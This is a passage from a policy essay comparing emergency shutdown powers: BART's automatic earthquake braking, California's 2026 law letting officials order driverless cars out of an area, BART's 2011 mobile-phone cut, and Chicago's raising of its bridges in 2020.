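At 70 mph a train covers 31.3 metres a second, so if a supervisor takes ten seconds to notice the bell, decide and reach for the radio, the train travels 313 metres at full speed. It then travels about another 434 metres during 20 seconds of steady braking. The table shows how fast the train would be going when the shaking arrived if it lost speed at a constant rate.

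| Warning | Speed when shaking arrives, automatic braking | Speed with a ten-second human delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds | 27 mph | 27 mph |
| 30 seconds | 27 mph | 27 mph |
| 20 seconds | 27 mph | 48.5 mph |
| 10 seconds | 48.5 mph | 70 mph |
| None | 70 mph | 70 mph |

A train's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed. Compared with its energy at 70 mph, a train has about 15% at 27 mph and about 48% at 48.5 mph. With 20 seconds of warning, the human delay therefore leaves the train with more than three times as much energy when the shaking arrives.

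Only distant earthquakes give 50 seconds of warning, enough for a supervisor to take half a minute to decide and the train still to slow down in time. The strong shaking travels at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second. If ShakeAlert needs five seconds to issue a message and the train needs 20 to slow to 27 mph, the earthquake has to be about 88 kilometres away for the train to reach that speed before the shaking arrives. If a person takes ten seconds to decide, the distance increases to about 120 kilometres.

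The earthquake that worries the region most would probably be closer. The Los Angeles Times article *Magnitude 3.8 earthquake centered in Oakland shakes Northern California* (2026) cites 2015 USGS estimates that give the Hayward fault, which runs through the East Bay, a 14.3% chance of producing an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more by 2045, about twice the chance for either the Calaveras or the San Andreas fault. In a Hayward earthquake, trains might still be at full speed when the shaking started, and automation would help only by braking sooner than a person could.

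Real earthquakes have provided little evidence of how much automatic braking helps, so the case for it rests mainly on physics and drills. BART reports that the system worked as expected when a magnitude 6.0 earthquake struck near Napa in 2014, but the earthquake came at 3:20 a.m., when no trains were running.

### What people still decide

People chose the threshold, and other users of the same data have chosen different ones. ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) explains that phones can sound when the predicted shaking is only "weak" (intensity III), so a passenger's phone may go off on a train that doesn't need to slow down. Christie Rowe, who directs the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, told Palma that she would rather get an alert and feel nothing than miss one that mattered. That preference is reasonable for a phone owner, who loses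 a few seconds, but a railway that slowed its trains at intensity III would delay everyone on board, and more often.

Technicians keep the sensors working. Cal OES's *California Earthquake Early Warning Business Plan Update* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the state's stations need maintenance each month, from updating software to replacing severed cables.

BART's staff also test the system every quarter during passenger service by having a server simulate an earthquake, which slows real trains. In a drill described in BART's *October 16* (2025), about 60 engineers spread out across all 50 stations to practise inspecting them for damage.

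After a real earthquake, BART normally holds trains where they are for at least five minutes in case a larger one follows. It makes an exception for trains in the Transbay Tube under San Francisco Bay and in the Caldecott tunnel. BART does not give the reason, but holding passengers underground or under water after an earthquake could create a new danger.

Control-centre staff then check the intensity, any alarms and reports of damage. Train operators move off slowly, watching the track. If the earthquake was small, trains may return to normal speed before the five minutes are up, according to BART. After a large one, operators wait for permission or proceed very slowly to the next station. Once inspectors have cleared the track, the control centre orders a return to normal service. BART thus combines a standing authorisation for braking with prior approval for release, because a seismometer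 cannot detect a cracked support or a bent rail.

### Two slow mornings in 2026

At 7:01 a.m. on Monday 2 February 2026, a magnitude 4.2 earthquake struck near San Ramon, east of Oakland. It was part of a swarm that had begun half an hour earlier, according to CBS Sports' *Earthquake hits Super Bowl week in San Francisco* (2026). BART told passengers to expect delays of up to 20 minutes across the system while trains ran at reduced speeds during track inspections. CBS News (2026) reported no significant damage, although items had fallen off shelves.

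On 13 August a magnitude 3.8 earthquake near the Oakland Zoo caused a similar delay. The USGS had at first put it at 4.1.

It is unclear whether software or people slowed the trains on either morning. In February the USGS announced that ShakeAlert had activated, according to Underscore SF (2026), but the shaking may not have passed BART's own threshold. In August the Los Angeles Times reported light shaking in Oakland and San Leandro. Light shaking corresponds to intensity IV, and BART's servers act only above that level. The first, higher estimate may have triggered the braking, or controllers may have ordered it, as they have long done after small earthquakes. In an older BART article, a train controller described a five-minute hold and a slow inspection as routine on the day of a magnitude 3.3 earthquake.

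Automatic braking causes only part of the 20-minute delay. A train that runs for five minutes at 27 mph instead of 70 mph loses about three minutes. Most of the rest comes from trains queuing behind one another and from track inspections, which BART would have to do whether a person or the system had applied the brakes.

Metrolink, the commuter railway around Los Angeles, has had ShakeAlert connected to its train-control system since 2023 and can stop trains as well as slow them. Mass Transit's *Metrolink to deploy Earthquake Early Warning System during worldwide earthquake drill* reports that a magnitude 5.2 earthquake near Julian, in San Diego County, halted three trains in April 2025. Cal OES describes the damage as little to none. The stop was probably unnecessary in hindsight, though nobody could have known that in the seconds available.

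### The Nevada earthquake that did not happen

Shortly after 8 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert falsely reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. People as far away as San Francisco received phone alerts telling them to drop, cover and hold on. USGS staff, who are on duty around the clock, checked the data and cancelled the event, but only after the alert had gone out.

Five seismometers had supplied the data. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), published on 13 January, gives the agency's preliminary findings. Faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres caused false readings from three stations. A fourth had a broken seismometer, and a fifth, in a town, picked up local noise. The software's safeguards against such signals were insufficient.

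Requiring four sensors to agree protects best when the sensors fail independently. If each had a one in 100 chance of a false reading at a given moment, four particular sensors would all be wrong only once in 100 million moments. But here one communications fault affected three stations, so it took only two more faults to affect all five. *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) reports that Rowe traced part of the trouble to a faulty power system at one station. Angie Lux, a scientist at the Berkeley laboratory that helps run ShakeAlert, told Graff that the system should have discarded the bad data.

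It was the first alert of its kind since public warnings began in 2019. KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’* quotes the operators of MyShake, the state's phone app, as saying the system had delivered more than 170 real alerts in that time.

BART's trains probably did not react to the false alert, though neither the USGS nor the journalists who covered it reported whether they did. USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert Message Summary* (2025), an automatic record of the event, forecast only weak shaking, intensity III, in Sacramento. BART's network is further from the supposed epicentre than Sacramento, so the forecast there should have been no higher, and BART acts only above intensity IV. This assumes that BART's servers did not calculate a different result from the same faulty data.

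The immediate remedy was to disconnect some Nevada stations temporarily. In January the USGS was still working on changing how the software recognises false triggers without slowing the alerts. Five members of Congress had asked which safeguards existed in a December letter published by Rep. Kevin Mullin's office (2025). In March 2026 the USGS's automatic detection system listed several more earthquakes that had not happened, of magnitude 3.2 to 3.8. These did not set off loud alarms on phones (SFist, *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out*, 2026). They may have had a different cause, but they suggest that false detections were not a one-off.

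### When a rule can replace a decision

The false alert would be a strong argument against automatic braking if a needless slowdown did much harm. Let *p* be the chance that a train is in real danger when the warning arrives, *H* the harm that slowing would prevent, and *C* the cost of slowing for nothing. Slowing is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + H)

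Suppose the harm prevented by slowing, *H*, is 999 times the harm caused by a needless slowdown. Slowing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above one in 1,000. If a supervisor had to check each warning first, the train would start braking later, which would reduce *H*.

BART's rule is acceptable without a person approving each use because several conditions all apply. There are only seconds to act. The trigger is a physical measurement, so engineers can test it, count its errors and adjust it. The response is mild, since a train at 27 mph is still moving and under control. A false alert does little harm, as BART shows by slowing trains full of passengers in its quarterly drills. The rule also treats everyone on the train alike and does not identify or follow anybody.

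Having only seconds to act would not by itself justify skipping the human decision. If a mistake could kill people, the system would need much better evidence than ShakeAlert's first estimate. If there is plenty of time, the main reason for skipping the decision disappears, even if a mistake would do little harm. When BART cut mobile-phone service in its stations in 2011 because of an expected protest, its officials had time to deliberate.

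### A reported bomb or gunman

Reports of an attack may be just as urgent, but they meet fewer of these conditions.

| Condition | Earthquake warning | Reported bomb | Reported gunman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only seconds to act | Yes | Sometimes, but often unknown | Often |
| Physical trigger | Yes | Usually a call or a suspicious bag | Usually a call |
| Mild safe state | Yes, 27 mph | Depends on where the bomb is | Depends on where the gunman is |
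| Cheap false alert | Yes, about three minutes | No, if it empties a station | No, if it empties a station |
| No individual singled out | Yes | Yes, for a closure | Not if cameras search for a suspect |

The hardest of these problems for a designer is the lack of a single safe state. If the gunman is on the platform, an approaching train should stay away from the station. If the gunman is on the train, passengers need to get off, and the next station may be the best place for that. In that case, a rule that slowed every train to 27 mph would keep them shut in with the attacker for longer.

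A trigger that relies on telephone reports would also be open to abuse. Earthquakes do not adapt to BART's threshold, but a hoaxer who learned that one call stopped the trains could call every morning. Gunshot sensors would make hoaxes harder, though they would still have to distinguish gunshots from fireworks.

Emergency restrictions are also harder to lift after a security threat than after an earthquake. An inspector can look at the track after an earthquake and confirm that it is intact, but officers may have to search a whole station after a bomb threat before anyone can reopen it, and a gunman can move to a place they have already searched.

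A narrower rule might still be worthwhile. When an attack is reported at a station, software could hold approaching trains at the previous platform with their doors open while a controller checks the report. If the report is false and the check takes two minutes, the hold disrupts service less than BART's slowdown. But the hold should not lapse by itself, because trains would then head towards a possible gunman if the controller was too busy to respond. It would be safer to alert a second controller after two minutes and let either of them release the trains. A person would still have to make separate decisions about closing the station and searching the cameras for a suspect.

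## Ordering driverless cars out of an area: California's rules of 2026

BART's engineers decided in advance when trains should slow, but under California's rules for driverless cars, an official decides each time and a company's software carries out the order. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer, firefighter or emergency dispatcher has been able to send an emergency geofencing message to a driverless-car company, which then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

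The power comes from Assembly Bill 1777, which Assemblymember Phil Ting wrote and the governor signed in September 2024. Ting's office promised that the bill would give emergency crews better tools for dealing with driverless cars (Office of Assemblymember Phil Ting, 2024). Ting told the trucking magazine Land Line that the bill responded directly to incidents in San Francisco, where the cars had got in the way of fire engines, driven into crime scenes and dragged a pedestrian.

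### What the law requires

Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* (2024) reproduces the Vehicle Code section that the bill created. The section defines an emergency as "a sudden, unexpected occurrence demanding immediate action" to prevent or limit harm to life, health, property or essential public services. Dispatchers, police officers and first responders may send a message, and the list is open-ended, so other officials may qualify. The sender does not need a supervisor's approval.

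A message must identify the area, by street address, intersection, coordinates or any other reasonable means, and give an initial duration based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency. An official may extend that duration where necessary. The law sets no limit on the length or number of extensions and has no procedure for ending a closure early. The message therefore includes the action, place and time that a proper authorisation needs, but the sender does not have to give a reason.

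The law sets several time limits for the company:

| Duty | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Give an official the information needed to start sending messages | 30 business days |
| Answer the emergency telephone line | 30 seconds |
| Connect an official beside a car to a remote operator, through the car's voice device | 30 seconds |
| Direct the fleet to leave or avoid an area | 2 minutes |
| Have every car out of the area | None |

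The person who answers the phone must know the status of all the company's cars on public roads. That person must be able to immobilise a car, make it move as an official directs, or let the official move it. If a car has an override system for someone physically present, the company must give police and firefighters access to it and train them to use it. Driverless lorries are exempt from the voice device and override rules, but their operators must still obey geofencing messages.

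Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, notes that federal law might override the voice device requirement, because the federal road safety agency regulates vehicle design. That objection would not apply to the messages, because an instruction to a company about where to send its cars is not a design requirement.

Section 38751 sets no fine for ignoring a message. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) enforces the rule mainly through the company's permit. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies that run lighter vehicles to certify that they will meet the two-minute limit. If a company breaks the regulations, the DMV can reduce its fleet size, area or hours, require a person in each car, or suspend or revoke the permit. It normally gives 30 days' notice of a suspension but can act at once against an imminent hazard. The company can ask for a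 hearing.

### Following one message

Suppose a fire captain finds a gas leak at a junction at 6 p.m. She radios a dispatcher and asks for driverless cars to stay half a mile away for 90 minutes. The dispatcher sends the message at 6:03.

Under the law, an official sends a message to a particular manufacturer, so if three companies run cars in the city, the dispatcher has to contact all three or use software that does so. This will be quick only if the fire department has already arranged it with each company. A company has 30 business days, about six weeks, to provide the details, so a department that first thinks of the power during a gas leak may be unable to use it.

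The companies must direct their fleets to leave or avoid the area by 6:05. No employee has to approve the order, so a company could automate this step and comply within seconds. If a company takes the full two minutes, a car approaching at 25 mph travels another 0.8 miles and may enter the area without the company breaking any rule.

The cars already inside then have to drive out. Ignoring any delay in reaching the car, the time until the last one leaves is roughly:

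time to clear = time to issue the direction + distance to the boundary ÷ speed

The table assumes that the company uses its full two minutes and that the last car has half a mile to go.

| Traffic speed | Last car leaves after |
|---|---|
| 25 mph | 3.2 minutes |
| 10 mph | 5 minutes |
| 2 mph | 17 minutes |
| Standstill | When someone moves it |

The company has complied with the two-minute rule in all four cases. Its legal duty ends when it issues the command, but the captain needs the cars to carry it out.

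At 6:15 the captain sees a driverless car still standing near the leak, and she cannot tell whether it has received the order. An earlier version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) would have required each car to carry a signal that worked from at least 100 feet away and showed whether the car was disabled, whether a remote operator was dealing with it, or whether it was following an official's direction. The enacted law has no such requirement.

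An emergency responder who needs a driverless car moved has to ask the operator, through the car's voice device or by telephone. Someone should answer within 30 seconds, but the operator can move the car only if it still has a data connection and a clear path. Otherwise a firefighter has to use the override, if the car has one, or call a tow truck.

The message expires at 7:33 unless an official extends it.

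### From "prohibited" to "direct"

The DMV originally proposed a stricter rule, as its marked-up draft, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, shows. In the first version, driverless cars could not operate in the area until the agency that sent the message allowed them back. The revised version requires the company to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area for the period the official sets.

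The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records 80 written comments and 30 speakers at a public hearing. Some commenters objected that the geofencing proposal went beyond what the legislature had enacted, and the DMV agreed.

The change matters most when a car gets stuck. Under the first version, a company with 40 cars stalled in the area would arguably have been breaking the rule, however quickly it had responded. The final version lets the company comply by issuing the direction on time. The objection was legally sound, because section 38751 requires only a direction. It also had a practical basis, because no company can guarantee that a car boxed in by fire engines will leave.

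But the DMV could have kept some pressure on companies to clear the cars by making them state their response times, locations and staff numbers for retrieving stopped vehicles, as its draft required. It dropped this requirement after commenters said that the information changes with circumstances. It also dropped fixed deadlines for companies to answer its inquiries about incidents, which would have been 72 hours for a preliminary notice and ten days for a full request. Companies must now make a good-faith effort to reply within a reasonable time, and the DMV can demand a faster answer when the danger is serious.

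The final rule is better at ending a closure because the closure lapses by itself. Under the draft, an area would have stayed closed until the agency remembered to reopen it. But the captain may be too busy to extend the closure while gas is still leaking, and cars could then return to the junction. The company could reduce this risk by warning the dispatcher ten minutes before the message expires.

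California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) makes the rule sound stronger than it is. The announcement states that any car inside the area "must exit", that no others may enter, and that violations may lead to restriction or suspension of the company's permit. A fire chief who had read only the announcement would expect the street to be clear of driverless cars a couple of minutes after sending a message. The DMV might still use its general power over unsafe operations against a company whose cars repeatedly stayed put, but it would have to show more than a missed deadline.

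### Two stoppages in San Francisco

Large numbers of driverless cars have twice blocked San Francisco's streets, in conditions that would also make a geofencing order hard to carry out. The cars belonged to Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

The first stoppage came during a power cut in December 2025, before the law took effect. Barmann (2026) writes in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that the cars caused gridlock because they could not get through intersections where the traffic signals were out. A geofencing message would probably have kept more cars from arriving. It would have helped less with the cars already there, since a car that cannot cross a dark intersection may be unable to leave the area.

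The second came on 4 July 2026, three days after the law took effect. Crowds had gathered to watch fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge, which was closed to traffic. As they left, dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in the Presidio, the parkland beside the bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some ran out of power and some had to be towed. One car carrying passengers drove over a lit firework, and another, empty car caught fire. Nobody was hurt in either incident. Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion" for disrupting several of its vehicles.

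Neither ABC7 San Francisco nor Barmann mentions a geofencing message that night, so the gridlock is not evidence that one failed. But it does show that lost communications and a shortage of remote staff could stop a fleet from obeying one. Many people in the area lost mobile-phone service, and Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless cars, told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without communications cannot get help. He also estimated that a few dozen remote assistants advise cars in difficulty, too few to help 100 stuck cars at once.

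If 30 assistants each need five minutes to free a car, for example, they need 20 minutes to free 100. A geofencing message could add to the queue of cars waiting for help, because it would reroute every car in the area at once. The company might also need some of the same assistants to answer the emergency line within 30 seconds.

An early message would have had the best chance of helping on 4 July, because cars could still have turned away before the roads filled. But it is doubtful whether officials could lawfully have sent one then, because a fireworks display on a public holiday is neither sudden nor unexpected. Once stalled cars were blocking main roads, officials could more plausibly have claimed an emergency, but by then many cars could not move. The Washington metro's rule to stop all trains for smoke had the same weakness.

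San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to the state's transportation secretary in mid-July to ask for new rules on driverless cars at major events and in emergencies. In the letter, which Barmann quotes, Lurie described cars "immobilized in travel lanes" and bringing traffic to a standstill. He wanted companies to share more operational information with local agencies and to prove before deployment that they could keep people moving and respond to breakdowns in real time. He apparently did not ask for a complete ban on driverless cars at major events.

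Waymo replied that it had served some of the city's biggest events, including World Cup matches and the Super Bowl, and would keep working with city agencies. That experience is relevant, but Waymo's cars have now blocked traffic during both a power cut and a holiday crowd, so successful events alone do not show whether it can clear an area in bad conditions. In its own letter to the city, Uber, which competes with Waymo for passengers, had blamed Waymo for much of the gridlock.

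Lurie's demand for proof could fill part of the gap in the law. A city could send a test message on an ordinary evening and ask the company to report, minute by minute, how many cars remained in the area. It could then repeat the test in heavy traffic and with the data connection to a few cars switched off. BART already runs drills with passengers on board, and a drill that detoured some robotaxis would be hardly more disruptive.

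### Checking the sender

The law lets officials use any commonly available means of communication, which is convenient in an emergency, but it has no rule for how a company should check who is calling, so anyone with a telephone could pretend to be a dispatcher. The company and the agency could agree on passwords or a secure web page when they exchange details, but they are not required to.

The regulations require companies to certify that their cars meet industry standards for resisting cyber-attacks and "false vehicle control commands". This protects the cars from hackers, but it may not help if a hoaxer tricks the company's staff or software into issuing a genuine command.

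The two-minute limit leaves little time to check whether a message is genuine. If the area is small and the period short, the company should probably obey first and call the agency afterwards, because a false message would send passengers on a detour, while a delay could leave cars in front of an ambulance. A false message that covered half the city or lasted for days would do far more harm, so it would be worth confirming such a message before moving the fleet, although the same two-minute limit applies.

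### Passengers

Section 38751 does not specify what should happen to people in the cars. A passenger heading to an address inside the area might have to get out at the boundary or ride somewhere else. The regulations require robotaxis to let passengers and remote staff talk to each other when a failure or other condition puts people in danger, but this does not guarantee that passengers will get help.

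In May 2026 Sherman Watson was in a Waymo car in San Francisco when two vandals attacked it. Barmann, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, writes that Watson was trapped for about ten minutes and could not get customer service to move the car while the attackers shattered the windscreen. No official had ordered the car to stop, but the law lets officials have cars immobilised, and a passenger stopped near a fire or a gunman could face a similar wait.

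An order to stay away can also harm people who are trying to escape. The law has no exception for a car on its way to collect someone. If officials closed a neighbourhood because of a wildfire, a driverless car that a blind resident had booked to get out might turn back at the boundary. Officials could avoid this by drawing a smaller area or arranging other transport, but they would have to think of it while dealing with the fire.

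### Protests and review

Police could send a geofencing message during a protest, but only if there is an emergency, which must be unexpected. A march announced weeks earlier does not meet that condition. The DMV's draft would have given police more room because it also covered "any risk to public safety", but the department removed that phrase to match the law. Damage to property still counts, so an officer might use a few broken windows as grounds to clear driverless cars from a much larger area.

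Ordering driverless cars away from a protest would restrict it less than closing a station or raising a bridge, since people could still walk, take a bus or use a car with a driver. It would be harder on people who cannot easily use those alternatives. It would also remove cameras, because robotaxis film their surroundings. Some protesters might welcome that, but the footage could also have shown how the police behaved.

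Nobody has to review a message afterwards. Section 38751 does not require the sender to record a reason or the company to report how long the area took to clear, and it gives the company no way to appeal a message. The DMV can investigate the companies, but the law gives it no role in checking whether officials had good grounds for their messages. Nobody has to publish the number of messages either, so the public cannot easily learn how often officials have used the power since July.

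The missing record would take little work to create. The agency would note the sender, the reason, the area and the duration, and the company would add when it received the message, when it directed its fleet and when the last car left. The DMV already requires companies to report the time and coordinates of vehicle immobilisations. By comparing those reports with a log of messages, the DMV could see whether a company had cleared an area or had only told its cars to leave.

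## Cutting services during protests: BART's telephone network and Chicago's bridges

When police use a geofencing message to send driverless cars away from a protest, protesters can still walk, telephone or catch a train. Officials in San Francisco and Chicago have also taken away some of those options. In August 2011 BART switched off mobile-phone service in several San Francisco stations to hinder a protest it expected that afternoon. On 30 May 2020 Chicago's mayor ordered the city's downtown bridges raised during protests and looting, and the city cut its train and bus services.

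Each measure affected everyone in the area, whatever their reason for being there. Officials controlled the equipment, so they could use it without anyone else's agreement.

### Three hours without a signal

On 3 July 2011 a BART police officer shot and killed Charles Hill at Civic Center station. A group protested there on 11 July. BART wrote in a letter to customers that one person climbed on top of a train, others held doors open, and the protest disrupted 96 trains, about two-thirds of those running in the rush hour.

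A month later BART's police learned of a plan for another protest on the platforms, on 11 August. By 10 August they knew the organisers meant to direct colour-coded teams by phone and have people text the positions of police officers. BART decided to cut mobile service for up to four hours from 4 p.m., when the protesters were due to gather. It restored service at 7 p.m. Phones stopped working on the underground platforms and in parts of the concourses above them, but still worked in the street and at above-ground stations.

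BART staff cut the service by switching off power to the mobile equipment in the stations, according to the Associated Press (2011). BART told the telephone companies only shortly beforehand. Computerwoche's *Bay Area Transit Police Cut Mobile Service to Thwart Protest* reports that BART first said it had asked the companies to cut the service, then corrected this within hours.

BART's letter does not name the official who made the decision. Lynette Sweet, a member of BART's board, objected afterwards, telling the Associated Press, "We really don't have the right to be this type of censor."

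The legal basis was just as vague. The letter cites no statute that allowed the cut and relies instead on BART's duty to keep passengers safe and its rule against protests beyond the ticket gates. CommLawBlog's *Can Your Local Police Shut Down Cell Phone Service* (2012), written by communications lawyers, asked whether owning the hardware gave BART the right to disrupt its passengers' calls, and called the question "uncharted waters".

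### The safety argument and the reply

BART's case for the cut rests on the dangers of disrupting an underground railway. When protesters hold one train at a platform, the trains behind it have to stop too, some of them in tunnels. Passengers keep arriving, and on a crowded platform someone may fall five feet onto a track with an electrified rail. Medical help takes longer to reach anyone on a stopped train, and passengers may climb out into the tunnel. After 11 July, BART had good reason to take these dangers seriously. Cutting phone service also let the trains keep running, whereas closing the stations would have stopped thousands of people from getting home.

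During the shutdown, a passenger who saw someone fall onto the track could not have called 911. One passenger told Computerwoche that cutting off 911 was "extremely irresponsible". BART had anticipated the problem and sent more than 120 extra police and operations staff, with radios, to four downtown stations and the trains between them. Passengers could also use courtesy phones on the platforms or intercoms on the trains. Nobody reported an emergency to BART during the three hours, so the precautions never had to cope with a fire or a crush, when hundreds of people might have needed help at once.

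BART also credited the cut with preventing the protesters from coordinating. But it had also sent large numbers of staff to the same stations, so it is hard to tell how much the cut contributed.

On free speech, BART argued that nobody has a right to protest on its platforms and that it lets people protest, with a permit, in the areas outside the ticket gates. But the cut also reached parts of the concourses, where those areas usually are. It also kept people who were not protesting from communicating in ways BART's rules did not forbid, such as texting their families.

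A bomb that could be set off by phone would be a much stronger reason to cut phone service than BART had in August 2011, because the phone would be part of the weapon. BART expected people to use their phones to send messages, only some of which would have helped them break the law.

### BART's own policy

On 1 December 2011 BART's board unanimously adopted a *Cell Service Interruption Policy*, which reserves future cuts for "the most extraordinary circumstances". The policy's examples include phones used to detonate explosives or help with violent crime, but it also covers destruction of BART's property and "substantial disruption" of BART's service.

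The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, had asked for changes the night before the vote. According to CBS News, it wanted the policy to require that the safety benefits of a cut outweigh the safety risks. The condition improved the policy because it makes officials consider the emergency calls they would block. But a protest that stopped 96 trains would surely count as a substantial disruption, so BART could have argued that its new policy allowed the August cut. EFF, a digital-rights group, objected that the policy still permitted shutdowns during constitutionally protected protests.

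The FCC's chairman, Julius Genachowski, praised the policy and promised national guidance that would set a "high bar", according to Next TV's *FCC to Provide Guidance on Cell Phone Service Interruptions*. In March 2012 the agency opened an inquiry into when, if ever, governments may interrupt wireless service for public safety (*Commission Seeks Comment on Certain Wireless Service Interruptions*). EFF and two other groups wanted a formal ruling that state and local governments cannot do so as a matter of policy. The FCC apparently never issued the ruling or the guidance.

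### A judge first, or within 24 hours

California went further than the FCC. Section 7908 of its Public Utilities Code required officials to get a court order before cutting a communications service. In an extreme emergency they could cut the service first, but they had to apply to a court within six hours, or later if the emergency made that impossible.

In *Government Interruption of Communication Service* (2015), the California Law Revision Commission, which advises the state on improving its laws, found gaps in section 7908. The most significant was that the section did not guarantee people a chance to challenge a service cut in court afterwards. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1034* (2017) repealed the section and put a fuller version in the Penal Code. The new rules explicitly cover transit districts, which include BART.

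An official who wants an order must apply in writing and under oath. The judge may grant it only on finding that:

- there is probable cause to believe that someone is using the service, or will use it, for an unlawful purpose;
- without immediate action there will be serious, direct and immediate danger to public health, safety or welfare;
- the cut is narrow enough not to infringe protected speech or other rights;
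- people will still have ample other ways to communicate.

The application must also state that officials have considered the practical disadvantages, including any disruption of emergency calls. The order must specify the service, the area and the duration. The judge can set a fixed period or let officials end the cut when they decide the danger has passed.

Officials may cut the service without an order if there is immediate danger of death or great bodily injury, there is too little time to reach a judge, and the cut would meet the grounds for an order. (Police can also cut off the phones of a hostage-taker or someone resisting arrest behind a barricade.) For an urgent cut that started at 4 p.m., the deadlines would be:

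| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Apply for a court order, if possible | 10 p.m. the same day |
| Otherwise, send the court a signed statement of intent to apply | 10 p.m. the same day |
| Apply at the latest, with a sworn explanation for the delay | 4 p.m. the next day |
| Judge rules on the application | None |

EU law has a similar 24-hour limit for seeking approval of an urgent live facial recognition search.

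BART's cut would probably have failed the test for acting without an order. Its police had the decisive information on 10 August, at least 16 hours before the cut began, which left enough time to find a judge. If BART had applied for an order, it would have had a fair case on unlawful use and on danger. BART would have had more trouble showing that the cut was narrow, since every passenger on the affected platforms was disconnected, or that a courtesy phone connected to a station agent was an ample alternative.

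The deadlines would not have helped the protesters much, because service came back after three hours and an agency could have met the six-hour deadline by filing its first paper after the cut was over. Later approval suits a metro closure better than a protest, because a protest planned for the evening rush hour loses much of its point if a judge rules only the next day that it should have gone ahead. Requiring officials to go to a judge beforehand therefore matters far more for a planned protest than requiring them to go afterwards, and they usually know about such a protest early enough to seek approval first.

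### Checking that the request is genuine

The federal government has a separate procedure for shutting down mobile networks, Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303), which grew out of a mistake in New York. After the July 2005 bombings of London's transport system, US authorities cut mobile service in four New York road tunnels in case of a similar attack, without telling the phone companies or the public. *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*, by the president's telecommunications advisory committee (NSTAC), describes the disorder this caused at a time when people most needed their phones.

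The government approved SOP 303 in March 2006. A shutdown request can come from a state's homeland security adviser, someone the adviser has designated, or the operations centre of the federal Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The National Coordinating Center, a federal office that deals with the telephone companies, confirms that the request is authentic and questions the requester to determine whether the shutdown is necessary. It then notifies the companies in the affected area, which may be a single tunnel or a whole city. Restoring the service follows a similar process.

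The centre checks who is asking and why, whereas California's driverless-car law requires neither check. Under SOP 303, a telephone company deals with one office it knows, so a hoaxer would have to deceive that office first.

The procedure would not have stopped BART, because BART did not need a telephone company to act for it. Under California's present law, officials who want to cut off all of a service's customers in an area must send the court order, or in an urgent case their signed statement, to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. That office decides whether to ask the federal government to carry out the cut. Its review adds an independent check but also delays a process meant for urgent cases.

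The public cannot assess how good the federal check is because the government has kept the questions secret. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, asked for them in 2012 and sued when DHS refused. A federal judge ruled in its favour, but on appeal the D.C. Circuit held in *Electronic Privacy Info. v. DHS* (2015) that much, and perhaps all, of SOP 303 was exempt from disclosure because releasing it could endanger lives in an emergency. EPIC (2015) noted that DHS might still have to release some parts.

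The secrecy has a decent reason, since anyone who knew the questions could prepare convincing answers. But it prevents outsiders from learning whether the centre asks about emergency calls or about lawful protests nearby. DHS could publish the criteria for a shutdown and keep only the authentication steps secret.

### Chicago, 30 May 2020

Protests spread across the United States after a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd in May 2020. In central Chicago, people marched against police violence while others looted shops. The city's Office of Inspector General examined the official response in its *Report on Chicago's Response to George Floyd Protests and Unrest* (2021).

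Mayor Lori Lightfoot decided on 30 May to raise the bridges over the Chicago River. Officials had discussed the idea during protests at a NATO summit in 2012 and rejected it as an ineffective way to control crowds. Block Club Chicago's *Even Police Thought Raising Chicago's Bridges Was A Bad Idea During Unrest* (2021) reports the watchdog's findings on how the city carried out the decision. The emergency management office had asked the city's transport department a day or two earlier whether it could raise the bridges, but had not told it to keep crews ready. The department had to call in off-duty workers and assembled two crews, so it could raise only two bridges at a time. Rain had flooded parts of the machinery, and nobody had carried out the usual tests.

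The first bridge, at Michigan Avenue, began to rise at about 4:30 p.m. About 150 officers, some on horseback, used batons to push protesters off the next bridge, at Wabash Avenue. Activists told the watchdog that police gave no order to leave and that officers punched, kicked and beat people. A police commander said that police had given an order, that peaceful protesters had left, and that those who stayed threw paint cans and other objects. Officers finished clearing the bridge at 7 p.m.

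That commander learned from a transport worker, not his superiors, that the Wabash bridge was about to rise. When it rose, it separated him from his officers.

The police superintendent, David Brown, had asked whether one person could press a button to raise a bridge. Such a button would have saved the time spent finding crews, but police would still have had to clear people off the Wabash bridge, which was the slowest and most violent part of the operation. A remote operator who pressed the button too early could have killed someone. Automation can help carry out an order like this faster, but the officials giving it still need to know who is on the bridge.

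Lightfoot's legal basis seems to have resembled BART's. The city's transport department operates the bridges and normally raises them for boats, so the mayor only had to tell her own staff to raise them for another purpose. California's rules on phone cuts cover only communications, so they would not have applied to the bridges even in California.

### Telling people to leave and closing the way out

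Chicago also restricted public transport. Active Trans, a group that campaigns for better transport, quotes the watchdog's findings in *Report shows mayor, police drove decisions to shut down transit, raise bridges*. The mayor's office, advised by senior police commanders, decided that trains should skip the downtown stops. One commander said that stopping people from the city's South Side was an aim. Staff at the Chicago Transit Authority (CTA), which runs the trains and buses, doubted that the police knew the network well enough to tell which changes would control the crowds.

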